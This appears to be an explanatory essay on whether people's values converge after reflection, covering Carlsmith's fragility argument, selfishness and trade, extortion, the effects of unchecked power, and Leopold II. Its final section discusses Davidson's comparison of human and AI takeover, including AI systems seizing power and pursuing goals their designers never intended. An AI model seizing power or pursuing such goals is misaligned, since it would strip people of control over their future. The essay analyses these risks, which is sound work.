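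Edith's niceness helps Frank less when their two kinds of bliss compete for the same matter. Like Bob when dividing ten units with Sally, Edith will keep everything unless her concern for Frank's values has diminishing returns, so that she cares more about giving him a first galaxy than a billionth. If she gave him a quarter of one per cent of the reachable galaxies, he would get 50 million. Someone who wanted to live well among friends would find this extravagantly generous, but Frank would see 99.75 per cent of what he had hoped for go to waste.

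The pointer could also fail. Edith has to know what Frank wants, and Carlsmith notes that she must not let her own values influence her idea of it, as people do when they buy presents they would like to receive. She also has to keep wanting to respect his wishes after reflection. As a utilitarian, she might decide that Frank's opinions about bliss have no value beyond the happiness they cause, and that honouring them is sentimental. A person with less systematic values might be more likely to go on respecting what other people want. Most people care to some extent about whether others get what they want, so Edith may not be typical enough to support the argument.

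### How far Carlsmith accepts the argument

Carlsmith expects readers to dislike where this reasoning leads. If any difference in values is ruinous, you can't trust anyone else with the future, however similar they are to you. You can't trust yourself for long either, because reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion may permanently change your values slightly. Only the person you are at this moment should rule the universe, and you will have changed by the time you finish that thought. He calls this "a yet-deeper atheism", meaning a loss of faith in other people's hearts that goes beyond a loss of faith in God.

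Carlsmith doesn't endorse it and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He claims that some common assumptions tend to lead towards it, including that intelligent agents seek power, that someone will optimise the future very intensely, that value is fragile, and that only consistency guides ethical reflection. He thinks all of these are open to question. He also advises against dwelling on how much you would like a universe that one particular person had optimised without limit, since few people could pass such an extreme test and societies have never relied on anyone passing it.

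In the follow-up essay, Carlsmith separates two claims that he had run together in the first. The first claim is that optimising hard for slightly different values leads to very different places. The second is that slightly different people would end up with different values after reflection. Either could be true without the other, and Edith's universe is a disaster for Frank only if both hold in their case. Carlsmith's best guess is that an extreme form of the second claim is false, because many small variations on one person would probably reach the same values. He also says he wouldn't be surprised if the futures that various people would choose on reflection were pretty great by his own standards.

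He admits that this is a hazy impression and would like to see more rigorous work on when fragility holds. People are useful to study here because we know far more about them than about future machines. If the differences between human values do little damage even under intense optimisation, we would have reason to suspect that the danger from some imperfect machines has also been exaggerated in discussions of fragility.

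## The butcher, the baker and the value of living among selfish people

Hardly anyone wants to fill galaxies with bliss, but nearly everyone wants good things for themselves and the people close to them. Carlsmith calls this a more mundane reason to expect human values to conflict, and he notes that history is full of such conflicts. In January 2024, soon after his essay appeared, two readers argued in the comments about how much this matters. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thought largely selfish people make good neighbours. Steven Byrnes, who had recently written about how innate drives shape people's values, replied that they are good neighbours only because they aren't entirely selfish.

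### More people and smaller shares

Barnett was attacking the claim that you become worse off, by your own selfish standards, whenever the world gains powerful agents who don't share your values. His argument runs as follows:

1. If human values don't overlap, every new person is an agent who doesn't share your values.
2. Each new person also reduces your share of the world's power.
3. The claim therefore implies that ordinary population growth is bad for you.
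4. But you would probably be no better off on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion, even though you would have about ten times as much relative power.
5. So the claim is false.

The fourth step depends on how population growth affects incomes. If the population grows tenfold and your share of output falls to a tenth of what it was, you break even when total output also grows tenfold. Barnett said that the best models of economic growth predict a larger increase. A bigger population has more inventors, and a vaccine or a better engine can benefit any number of people once designed. Suppose each doubling of the population raised income per person by 15 per cent. A tenfold increase would then make the average person about 59 per cent richer, despite the much smaller share.

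The evidence mostly supports him. After the Second World War, about eight million ethnic Germans expelled from eastern Europe settled in West Germany, increasing its population by almost a fifth. The economist Michael Peters estimated in 2022 that their arrival raised income per person by about 12 per cent after 25 years. Forethought makes a similar point about the United States, which would have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. The rest of the world would then benefit from the research of many more scientists.

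But people also compete for land, and sometimes this matters more. English labourers earned much better wages in the century after the Black Death, when there were far fewer of them. In *Disease and Development* (2007), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson studied countries where new medicines and public health campaigns reduced deaths from infectious disease after 1940. Their populations grew, but Acemoglu and Johnson found no sign that income per person rose as a result over the next forty years. Barnett claimed only that population growth is good for him at present, which seems likely in a rich country that depends more on ideas than farmland.

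Another reader pointed out that Barnett might be measuring the wrong thing, because given a long enough future, a smaller population would become just as rich and each person would keep a larger share. Barnett replied that without rapid technological progress he would be dead by then. He was also willing to put up with people whose values he disliked. He said that, purely for his own benefit, he would rather live in an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income than in the America of the 2020s.

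These answers make sense for someone who wants a long and comfortable life, because his comfort depends on how much he has, not on his share of the universe. They would not satisfy Edith, the utilitarian with plans for every reachable galaxy. She would see each newcomer with other plans as a competitor, however much the newcomer added to her salary.

Barnett's argument also assumes that people's values diverge. It gives a reason to doubt that divergence harms people who share power with many others, but no reason to expect convergence.

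Byrnes objected that Carlsmith had never said everyday selfishness makes other people worse off. Byrnes was quite sure that one person's ordinary choices don't tend to make a random stranger worse off, even by the standards the stranger would hold on reflection. He took the essay to be about what would happen if that person became dictator of the universe, in which case the stranger might be as unhappy with the result as with a universe of paperclips. Barnett answered that everyday cases were relevant because Carlsmith had brought up everyday selfishness himself.

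Byrnes seems to have read the essay correctly. Its warning was about agents who hold roughly all the power, and its question about whether selfishness would saturate is hardly about people with ordinary incomes. Barnett's argument is still useful against pessimists who conclude that other people are bad for them just because those people want different things.

### What keeps the baker honest

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that we do not expect our dinner from "the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker", but from their self-interest. Barnett quoted this passage to support his view that the world runs mostly on selfishness. Shortly before, in the post *AI alignment shouldn’t be conflated with AI moral achievement*, he had argued that most of what people consume also serves selfish desires.

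Barnett explained in later comments that by "selfish" he meant that people care overwhelmingly, though not exclusively, about themselves, their family, their friends and their tribe, in roughly that order. He said he knew no English word for such a person, except perhaps "normal". Most people who oppose a genocide in a distant country sincerely want it to stop, but few would give up much to stop it. This mixture of self-interest and partial concern for others fits what economists find when they ask people to share money with strangers.

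Byrnes agreed that the butcher and the brewer work mainly for money, but he thought people's concerns overlap in ways Barnett had left out. His example was that almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, though even complete egoists would agree on that. His better point was that most people care about one another, and about what others want, for its own sake. Sociopaths, by contrast, cooperate and tell the truth while it benefits them and betray people as soon as it doesn't. He put them at about 1 per cent of the population and thought they already do a lot of damage. If the world's population grew tenfold and all the new people were sociopaths, he would expect a catastrophe.

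His figure is about right on a strict definition. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy in the general adult population. They estimated its prevalence at 1.2 per cent using the checklist that clinicians commonly use in prisons, and at 4.5 per cent when they combined all the tests. Neither figure covers exactly the people Byrnes had in mind, because psychopaths are often impulsive, while his sociopaths wait for the right moment.

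Barnett thought that even a society of sociopaths would function. They would still have to trade to get their dinner, and they would want laws against theft and fraud because none of them would want to be a victim. Lies tend to come out, and people avoid doing business with known liars. He thought charitable giving could fall from 3 per cent of GDP to nothing, but the society would keep its markets and courts.

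Three per cent is too high. *Giving USA*, an annual estimate of American donations, puts them at about 2 per cent of GDP, and people in most other rich countries give less. A lower figure helps Barnett, since society would have less to lose. But donations don't measure most of what Byrnes thinks would disappear, such as the honesty of a baker who gives nothing to charity but would never put chalk in his flour.

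Some invented prices illustrate Barnett's point about repeated dealings. Suppose a baker makes £1 on an honest loaf and £3 on one bulked out with chalk. A customer who gets chalk never comes back, and one who gets good bread returns with probability *p* after each visit. Selling her good bread every time earns him 1/(1 − *p*) pounds on average, which is more than £3 if *p* is above two-thirds. Even a sociopath would therefore sell good bread to a neighbour who returns 95 per cent of the time, since her custom is worth £20, but he would sell the chalk loaf to a tourist who returns 10 per cent of the time, since hers is worth only £1.11.

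The baker's concern for his reputation will also protect the tourist if she can warn other customers, and so will an inspector who can fine him. But the inspector has to refuse the baker's bribe, and a witness may have to spend a day in court for a customer she has never met. In a society of complete egoists, somebody would have to pay people for each of these services and then pay others to check their work. This would be possible, but much more expensive than living among people who mostly behave decently when nobody is looking. Byrnes added that even fraud depends on such people, because a swindler can't deceive anyone where nobody trusts strangers.

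Parking tickets in New York provide some evidence for both men. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats ignore them. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from Kuwait left about 250 tickets unpaid per person each year, while those from Sweden, Norway, Canada and Japan left none. The city then gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 per cent. Even a mild penalty can have a large effect, as Barnett would expect. But the Swedes and Norwegians had paid without that penalty, though their own governments may have privately insisted on it.

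Adam Smith considered the same question in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought a society could survive, though less happily, without any affection between its members, as merchants deal with one another because it is useful. He did not think it could survive if its members were always ready to injure each other. Barnett's merchants refrain from injuring each other because it isn't in their interest, and Byrnes doubts that this is enough to restrain them.

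Barnett's later comments bring the two closer together. He suggests that people learn to treat certain rules as moral because this makes others trust them. You will more readily leave your bag in the baker's shop if you think he considers theft wrong than if you think he merely considers it bad for business. This works best if he really does consider it wrong, because it is hard to fake a conviction for years. He may then be honest with the tourist too, even though it costs him money. So self-interest could explain why people have moral convictions without making those convictions less sincere.

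It is less clear whether the baker would keep his conviction after reflection. If he learned where it came from, he might see it as a habit he could drop whenever it stopped benefiting him, or as one of the best things about himself. Trade leads people with very different aims to behave similarly, so peaceful markets are no stronger evidence for convergence than everyday selfishness is against it.

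### People with nothing to sell

The baker's self-interest provides dinner only for people who can pay. Adam Smith noted that a beggar depends mainly on other people's benevolence. Animals are in an even worse position, because the pig has no part in the bargain that benefits the butcher and his customer. If selfish people get along because each has something the others want, then anyone without property, skills or votes has to hope that somebody cares about them.

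Most people could end up in this position. Barnett expects AI to make human labour economically obsolete, though he thinks people will probably have time to prepare and can look forward to a comfortable retirement. He points out that retired people already live by trading their property and government benefits for what they need, rather than mainly by selling their labour. The comparison is fair as long as others keep respecting the property and paying the benefits, which they may stop doing once they no longer need the owners.

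Carlsmith is also cautious about relying on a balance of power among many AI systems with different aims, which some people find more reassuring than a single ruler. If one system wanted staples and another wanted thumbtacks, they could trade with each other and still leave nothing for anyone else. He concludes that goodness needs at least enough power to protect itself, but not a dictator's power.

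In his next essay, Carlsmith describes a world in which only hard power and ethics can make anyone respect a boundary, and asks whether ours is any different. The baker's customers have both kinds of protection, since they can take their money elsewhere and he would be ashamed to poison them. A beggar depends mostly on other people's ethics. The disagreement between Barnett and Byrnes about how much people care for strangers therefore matters much more to a beggar than to a customer.

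### Everyone wants only their own dinner

One reader of Carlsmith's essay described how people who care nothing for each other could still agree. If everyone wanted plenty of tasty food and nobody minded if others starved, they would all support building a machine that feeds everyone. The reader argued that your values don't always have to be in control for you to get what you want, as long as they are included.

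Each person in this example ranks worlds only by what they themselves get to eat. Sally is equally happy with a world where everyone eats and a world where only she does. The world where everyone eats is therefore tied for first in every person's ranking. Their values still differ under the definition of convergence, since Sally and Bob disagree about any world where only one of them eats, but everyone can be fully satisfied at once.

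This depends on there being enough food and on each person wanting only so much of it. If a hundred people have ninety dinners between them, they might all prefer a lottery to a fight, but some would go hungry.

The choice also depends on who builds the machine. If people need one another's help, a machine that feeds everyone is the obvious choice, because nobody would help build one that left them out. If Bob can build a machine alone, he has no reason to prefer one that feeds everyone to one that feeds only him. He wouldn't mind feeding Sally, but he wouldn't spend an extra minute to do it. Even slight concern for her would change his mind, because he would be giving up only that minute.

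### Trade between people who still disagree

People can also make deals over impersonal values. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2015 article "Moral Trade" discusses such deals, which are possible because people have different moral views. Suppose Ana thinks eating meat is a terrible wrong, while Tom thinks ignoring the poor is. Tom agrees to give up meat if Ana gives 1 per cent of her income to a charity that fights poverty. If each values the other's sacrifice at 10 points and loses 3 points by making their own, both gain 7 points by their own standards, without either persuading the other of anything.

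People who want opposite things can make such deals too. If two donors plan to give $1,000 each to opposing sides of a campaign over gun laws, their gifts will roughly cancel out. They would both do better to give the money to a charity they both like. But moral traders need to trust each other. Ana can't watch everything Tom eats, and he may have been about to give up meat anyway, in which case she has paid him for nothing.

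How much people can gain from trade depends on how their priorities differ. Suppose Edith cares mostly about distant galaxies, while Clara, a conservationist, cares mostly about protecting Earth's forests. Each controls half of Earth and half of the galaxies, and neither values what the other does with her share. On an invented scale, having all of Earth is worth 10 points to Edith and having all the galaxies is worth 90, while for Clara these values are reversed. Each starts with 50 points. If Edith swaps her half of Earth for Clara's half of the galaxies, each ends up with 90.

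Edith's fellow utilitarian Frank, who wants a slightly more exciting kind of bliss, can't make a deal like this with her. He also gives Earth 10 points and the galaxies 90, so she would want to keep anything he wanted from her just as much as he wanted to get it.

| Traders | Score for each before trading | Score for each after the best trade |
|---|---|---|
| Edith and Clara | 50 | 90 |
| Edith and Frank, if each thinks the other's bliss is worthless | 50 | 50 |
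| Edith and Frank, if each thinks the other's bliss is 95 per cent as good | 97.5 | 97.5 |

If Edith and Frank each think the other's bliss is nearly as good as their own, they have little to trade for because they already have almost everything they want. If each thinks the other's bliss is worthless, both lose half of what they hoped for, and trade can't help because they want the same galaxies. So we can't tell from a lack of possible deals whether two people nearly agree or are badly at odds.

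People with different values can sometimes make something that serves both views instead of dividing their resources. Suppose one group wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise. If the groups split 100 units of resources equally, each gets 50 units of what it wants. But if they can use all the resources to create people who are 80 per cent as blissful and 80 per cent as wise as possible, each gets the equivalent of 80. A mixture is better than an equal split whenever it gives each group more than half of what it would get if all the resources went to its own goal.

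More advanced technology may make good compromises harder to find. Forethought compares people who think a good life is full of pleasure with people who think it is one in which you get what you want. Today both groups want better health for everyone, but with much more advanced technology, the most pleasant life possible might be a uniform bliss in which people had hardly any meaningful preferences left to satisfy. If the best compromise gave each group only 30 per cent of what it wanted, both would do better by splitting the resources and living apart.

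Forethought also imagines two groups who make the improvements they both want, such as ending extreme poverty, until one side's ideal future rules out the other's. It still thinks that some form of trade or compromise is the most likely way for humanity to reach a near-best future, if conditions are right.

### When a deal becomes a threat

Carlsmith imagines a community of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and keep neat stacks of them in their backyards. Most people would think this a waste, but a traditional liberal would leave them alone, as she would a neighbour who collected stamps. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish to control what other people do with what is properly theirs. If nobody had such preferences, people with very different values could live side by side without negotiating over each other's hobbies.

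Ana minds what Tom has for dinner, and this meddling preference gives her a reason to trade with him but also gives other people a way to exploit her. For example, a landowner might find out how much Clara cares about forests. His own forest makes him a little money and he has no wish to burn it down, but he tells her he will unless she pays him. A trader offers to do something you want, but the landowner leaves Clara worse off than if he had never heard of her, because he offers only to refrain from something he would never have considered if she didn't care about trees.

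If Clara pays, other landowners will have a reason to make the same threat. If everyone knew she never paid, they would have no reason to threaten her, but she may have to let a forest burn to convince them. The landowner may also have to burn one to make his next victim believe him. If neither gives way, they both lose something they valued.

Losses like this could cancel out what people gain by trading. The swap with Clara raised Edith's score by 40 points. Suppose somebody with a share of the galaxies could threaten to fill them with suffering, which Edith would count as a loss of 1,000 points. If dealing with him created a 4 per cent chance that he would carry out the threat, her expected loss would be 40 points, as much as she gained from the swap. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who thinks the worst outcomes are much worse than the best ones are good.

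The safeguards Barnett relies on would prevent some threats. Extortion is a crime in most places, and a landowner known for it would have trouble finding business partners. But the law is much better at stopping someone who threatens to burn down Clara's house than someone who hints that he may clear his own land. The boundaries that protect people who collect paperclips also protect him. Carlsmith makes exceptions for serious harm. Nobody may torture another person, even in their own living room, and he thinks the same should apply to anyone who creates digital minds that can suffer. Such a rule would prevent the most frightening threats, but only where somebody had the power to enforce it.

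Pressure can do good. Forethought mentions that many countries gave up slavery and the slave trade because Britain pressed them to. But it also warns that groups that express very different moral views are more likely to try to coerce one another.

People who are nice in Carlsmith's sense are less likely to threaten anyone, but they are easier to threaten because they care what happens to more people. A complete egoist wouldn't pay to rescue a hostage he had never met, so nobody would take a stranger hostage to get money out of him. If reflection made most people kinder but left a few as ruthless as before, those few would have more ways to extort the others.

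## One person with unchecked power

When one person has unchecked power, nobody can limit or take back their control over other people's resources. That person doesn't have to worry about the police or business partners, as a landowner who threatens to burn his forest would. How everyone else fares then depends mainly on what the ruler wants. Pessimists expect the worst, since even fairly kind people look after themselves first.

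Whether a ruler leaves others worse off also depends on what we compare the outcome with. Suppose a woman gains control of a vast new source of energy and keeps 99 per cent of what it earns. Her neighbours may be richer than they are today but much poorer than they would be with equal shares. If the likely alternative was an owner who would have kept everything, they are better off than they would have been. People who argue about dictators often misunderstand each other because one is comparing the dictator's rule with the past ("he built the roads") and the other with a fair division ("he stole the oil").

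### What a ruler would leave for others

Suppose Agnes controls 1,000,000 units of resources and can do what she likes with them. Everyone today has 1 unit, including Ben, who has no power. The table shows how Agnes would divide the million under three invented sets of values. In the formulas, "ln" is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time a quantity doubles, so going from 1 unit to 2 matters as much to her as going from 500,000 to a million.

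| Agnes's wants | What she tries to maximise | Agnes keeps | Ben gets | An ideal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | ln(own) + 0.01 × ln(Ben's) | 990,099 | 9,901 | 0 |
| Never fading | own + 0.01 × Ben's | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading, plus an ideal | ln(own) + 0.01 × ln(Ben's) + 0.001 × (units spent on the ideal) | 1,000 | 10 | 998,990 |

If her wants fade, an extra unit raises her score by 1 divided by the amount she has when she keeps it, and by 0.01 divided by the amount Ben has when he gets it. She shares until the two gains are equal, which happens when Ben has a hundredth of what she has. If her wants never fade, each unit she gives away lowers her score by one point and adds back only 0.01, so she gives nothing. Her concern for Ben has a weight of 0.01 in both cases. He gets a share in the first case because she cares less and less about each further unit for herself.

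The ideal in the last row could be anything that doesn't refer to Agnes, such as filling the world with hymns. Each unit spent on it adds 0.001. She therefore stops spending on herself at 1,000 units, where another unit would add less than that, and stops giving to Ben at 10. She lives on a thousandth of her wealth, and most people would think her unselfish. Yet Ben gets about a thousandth of what he would get from an Agnes who only wanted to be rich. If she cared ten times as much about the ideal, he would have 1 unit, which is what he has today, and if she cared even more, he would be worse off.

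So a selfish ruler whose wants can be satisfied may do less harm than one who serves an impersonal ideal that others reject. This depends on the others rejecting the ideal. If the ideal were a world full of forests and Ben loved forests more than money, he might be delighted with his 10 units.

Even the 9,901 units look generous only by some standards. Ben would have 500,000 with equal shares, and 990,099 if he ruled and had the same fading wants. If he also values resources logarithmically, 9,901 units take him 70 per cent of the way from his present position to an equal share, while 10 units take him less than 18 per cent. If every unit matters equally to him, 9,901 units take him only 2 per cent of the way.

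The number of people matters too. Suppose there are 10,000 people like Ben. If Agnes's wants fade and she has a separate concern of 0.01 for each person, she keeps 9,901 units and gives each of them 99. But someone who feels much the same about a thousand strangers as about one may have a single concern of 0.01 for the whole group. The 10,000 people would then share 9,901 units, or 0.99 each, which is slightly less than they have now.

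### Whether the rich run out of wants

Forethought sets out an argument that great wealth would make people generous. Self-interested wants usually weaken quickly as they are met, because a second yacht adds less than the first. A wish to do good may weaken slowly or not at all, since the thousandth child someone saves matters as much as the first. Even a weak wish to do good would then outweigh self-interest once a person had enough. If Agnes's ideal were simply helping others, the case in the table's last row would be excellent for nearly everyone.

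We can test this argument by asking whether richer people give away a larger share of what they have. Someone whose wants fade but whose wish to help does not, with the weights in the last row, would give away about half of 2,000 units and 99.9 per cent of a million. If her wish to help fades as fast as her wants, as in the first row, she would give away 1 per cent whether she had a hundred units or a million.

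Wealthier people don't seem to give away a larger share of their money, at least not by much. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and says it may even be negative within rich countries. It puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively. This gives the optimists some support, but their argument predicts a much larger difference.

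However, billionaires keep most of the other 94 per cent invested rather than spending it on themselves. Some have promised to give away at least half of their fortunes during their lives or in their wills, so the annual figure may understate what they will eventually give. But a founder who keeps her shares also keeps control of her company, and control may be what she wants. That kind of self-interest has no obvious limit, even in someone who eats and dresses like her employees.

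Forethought gives several examples of self-interest that never saturates. A person might consider 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. He might collect galaxies as others collect stamps, or build ever more shrines to himself. He and a rival might each want to have the bigger works of art, which would give both a reason to keep building.

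A wish to outdo others would work differently in a ruler with no rivals. If Agnes wanted to be a hundred times as rich as Ben, she could leave him 9,901 units. If she wanted to be a million times as rich, she could leave him only about 1 unit, and she would have to keep him poor even if she had nothing left to buy.

Billionaires' giving is modest evidence against the hope that enough wealth makes people generous. It is weaker evidence about a ruler of galaxies, who would be millions or billions of times richer than any billionaire and have no company to lose. Like ordinary selfishness, it also shows only what people do before much reflection.

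### One king, two countries

Leopold II inherited the Belgian throne in 1865 and had to share power with a parliament and ministers. In 1885 the European powers also recognised him as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium, which he ran as his private property and never visited.

During Leopold II's reign, Belgium banned young children from industrial work and gave all adult men the vote, though some had more votes than others. In the Congo, his agents forced villagers to collect rubber and took hostages from villages that fell short. Soldiers cut off people's hands. Nobody took a census, but many historians think the population fell by millions through violence, hunger and disease.

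Bueno de Mesquita, in *Dateline Congo*, explains the contrast by the number of people a ruler has to keep happy. In Belgium, Leopold needed the support of many people, and good policies were the best way to win it. In the Congo, he depended on only a few, whom he could make "fat and happy" at everyone else's expense. Bueno de Mesquita had made the same argument in *Leopold II and the selectorate* (2007), where he set it against an explanation based on race.

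Leopold ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so a difference in character can't explain why he ruled them so differently. A difference in sympathy might, since he may have cared more about Belgians, whom he met and who resembled him, than about Africans he never saw. Racism surely made the cruelty easier for him and his agents. But it can't fully explain bad government in the Congo, because Mobutu, who was Congolese, ruled from 1965 to 1997 and enriched himself and his supporters while public services collapsed.

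Belgium's progress is also weak evidence of Leopold's values, since parliament passed the laws. A Belgian who judged the king by his conduct at home could easily have thought him fit to rule anywhere. Leopold was already rich in 1885, but his wants don't seem to have faded. He went on to spend Congo profits on palaces and monuments, including a triumphal arch in Brussels. It is hard to tell how much of this was for himself and how much for the glory of Belgium, but the villagers would have suffered either way.

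Even in the Congo, Leopold's power was not completely unchecked. Missionaries, journalists and a British consul reported what was happening, and after years of protest the Belgian parliament took the territory from him in 1908. The campaigners succeeded partly because Leopold was also king of Belgium, where people could read about him.

### Giving students power

Leopold had wanted a colony for years before he got one, and people who pursue power may differ from people who don't. To isolate the effect of power, researchers have to assign it at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), using versions of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide money.

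In their first experiment, 162 of 478 Swiss business students became leaders. By default a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. A leader could instead give up 10 points to give followers more, or gain 50 points by taking 60 from the followers as a group. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by taking 180 from the followers. The researchers varied the number of followers as well as the number of options. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would take points from the followers.

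| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Adding followers or options made leaders more likely to take, and leaders who had more of both took most often. The followers sat in the same room, but no leader knew which followers were theirs.

Power may not have changed what the leaders wanted. The extra option offered three times as much money, which may have been more than some of them would refuse. The loss of 60 points was also split among three followers, so each lost only 20. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to an official who steals a large sum from the public at little cost to each taxpayer.

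Their second experiment began by asking students what a responsible leader should do. About 81 per cent chose the default, 16 per cent the generous option and only 3 per cent the option of taking from followers. The researchers announced these results and then appointed leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Some leaders gained two more followers after five rounds and access to the more profitable option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking from followers, 47 per cent of those with less power never did so in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power.

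Almost all of these leaders agreed about how a leader should behave, but most of them behaved otherwise. They did harm without professing different values. Students who scored higher on a test of honesty took less at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. More than half of the leaders with less power also broke their own rule at least once, perhaps because they too could do so without anyone finding out.

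*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 177 leaders and also tested their moral reasoning. Leaders with more options acted more selfishly, and those with more followers relied less on principles of justice and the common good. If power affects moral reasoning in this way, it could interfere with the reflection that might otherwise improve a ruler.

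### Whether power corrupts or reveals

Results from other studies are more mixed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people whom researchers had briefly made to feel more or less powerful. On average, feeling powerful had no significant effect on how much people helped others.

The effect of power seemed to depend on whether anyone was watching. When helping was visible, powerful people helped more than people with less power, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When it was private, they helped less, by a little over a third of a standard deviation, though Zhu and colleagues couldn't rule out that this difference was due to chance. Only 23 of the 106 results clearly involved either visible or private helping. If the pattern holds, a ruler who cares about his reputation may be generous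 in public and much less so where nobody can see or complain.

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) describes a review, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants. The review found that power makes people feel better, pay more attention to rewards and act more freely. Powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive and take risks. Sabey compares power to caffeine, in that both strengthen whatever was already there.

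If he is right, it matters a lot who gets power. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are fifty times as likely as others to seize power. About a third of those who seize it would then be ruthless, even if power changed nobody. These figures are invented, but they show why a random person with absolute power might be much less dangerous than the person most likely to acquire it.

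The two effects call for different precautions. If the main problem is who seeks power, choosing rulers by lot or by careful selection would help. If power itself tempts ordinary people, as it did the Swiss students, even a carefully chosen ruler needs limits. None of the experiments gave anyone power for years, or over more than small sums of money for a few people, so they are weak evidence of how strong either effect would be in a dictator.

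### The dictator who thinks it over

Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought a dictator would probably work out what is good and then do it. On this view, advanced AI could help him reflect for the equivalent of millions of years and point out his mistakes. He would also be so rich that he could do good while giving up almost nothing he cared about. Unchecked power might even help, because he would no longer have to please supporters or fear rivals.

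Any hope that a dictator would use his power well depends on what kind of wish to do good he has. Forethought distinguishes between wanting particular things one believes are good and wanting to do whatever is best. A dictator of the first kind might sincerely want to help the poor, but would not change course if he learned that something else mattered more. Only a dictator of the second kind has a reason to keep asking whether he is wrong.

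Forethought doubts that many people are of the second kind. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. A dictator could do the same with AI advisers, letting them reflect for any length of time but forbidding them to question his religion or his nation's greatness. He might also be unable to understand their conclusions, just as a Sumerian priest would be unable to understand an explanation of online privacy.

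Learning the truth about morality might not help either. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without having any motivation to avoid it. If that is possible, the dictator could learn that it is wrong to keep his palace and keep it anyway. If it isn't, he has a reason to avoid learning this, much as people avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity.

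Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, also doubts that people would act on moral advice. The blogger expects that most people wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI told them that the suffering of wild animals was enormously important. But the blogger also argues that people have a reason to follow their wiser selves. If your drink is poisoned and you would refuse it if you knew, you already have a reason not to drink it.

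The example is persuasive because the drinker already wants to live. But when a dictator learns that reflection would make him give up his throne, the advice conflicts with what he wants now. He may think of his reflective self as a stranger who wants to depose him. Power could make him even less receptive. Bendahan and colleagues cite experiments in which powerful people tended to ignore advice and were worse at seeing things from other people's point of view.

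Reflection could also make a dictator more dangerous. An Agnes whose wants fade might think about ethics for a few years and decide that only one kind of experience has any value. She would then live more simply, and Ben's share would fall from 9,901 units to 10. If her conclusion were right, Ben might be wrong to complain, but he couldn't check it or stop her.

A single ruler also removes the chance for people with different values to trade, a safeguard Forethought considers more promising than everyone agreeing. Suppose that one person in a hundred would reach the right moral view after reflection. If power is widely spread, those people can trade with the rest and secure much of what matters. If one person chosen at random holds all the power, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody with the right view has anything to trade.

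### Rule by a human or by an AI

If a person or an AI is going to seize absolute power, the relevant comparison is between possible rulers. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. He calls the essay a rough research note and leans towards thinking the AI would be less bad.

Davidson starts by comparing the average person with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. AI developers can try to reward only good behaviour and can monitor their systems far more closely than anyone can monitor a child. Davidson thought the systems of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

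But an average AI and an average person wouldn't seize power, so he compares the ones that would. This makes the AI look worse, because its values are harder to predict. Suppose we score values so that the average human gets 0 and the average AI gets 1. Scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 3 for AIs, and only those scoring below −2 would seize power. The humans who seized it would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs are better on average.

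Davidson then questions whether takeovers result from bad values. An agent might seize power because it doesn't respect laws or other people's authority, while still wanting a world that most people would like. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to make it kind.

The people most likely to seize power worry him more. They may be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some may enjoy cruelty or want revenge, motives he thinks are less likely in an AI. But he notes that such people often treat others badly because it is useful, and a secure ruler with abundant resources would have less need to. Leopold's agents took hostages to force villagers to collect rubber. A ruler with machines to do that work would not need to coerce the villagers, but he would also have no practical reason to keep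 them alive.

Davidson also gives reasons to doubt his own conclusion. Developers may increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness. Such a system might pursue steady progress and efficient use of resources, and so fill the future with activity that has little value to humans. He expects AI rulers to make fewer disastrous mistakes, but a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid them too.

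In the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader objected that trained systems often learn goals their designers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours in photographs may learn to identify rulers instead. The reader also argued that an AI takeover was much more likely than a human takeover to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead.

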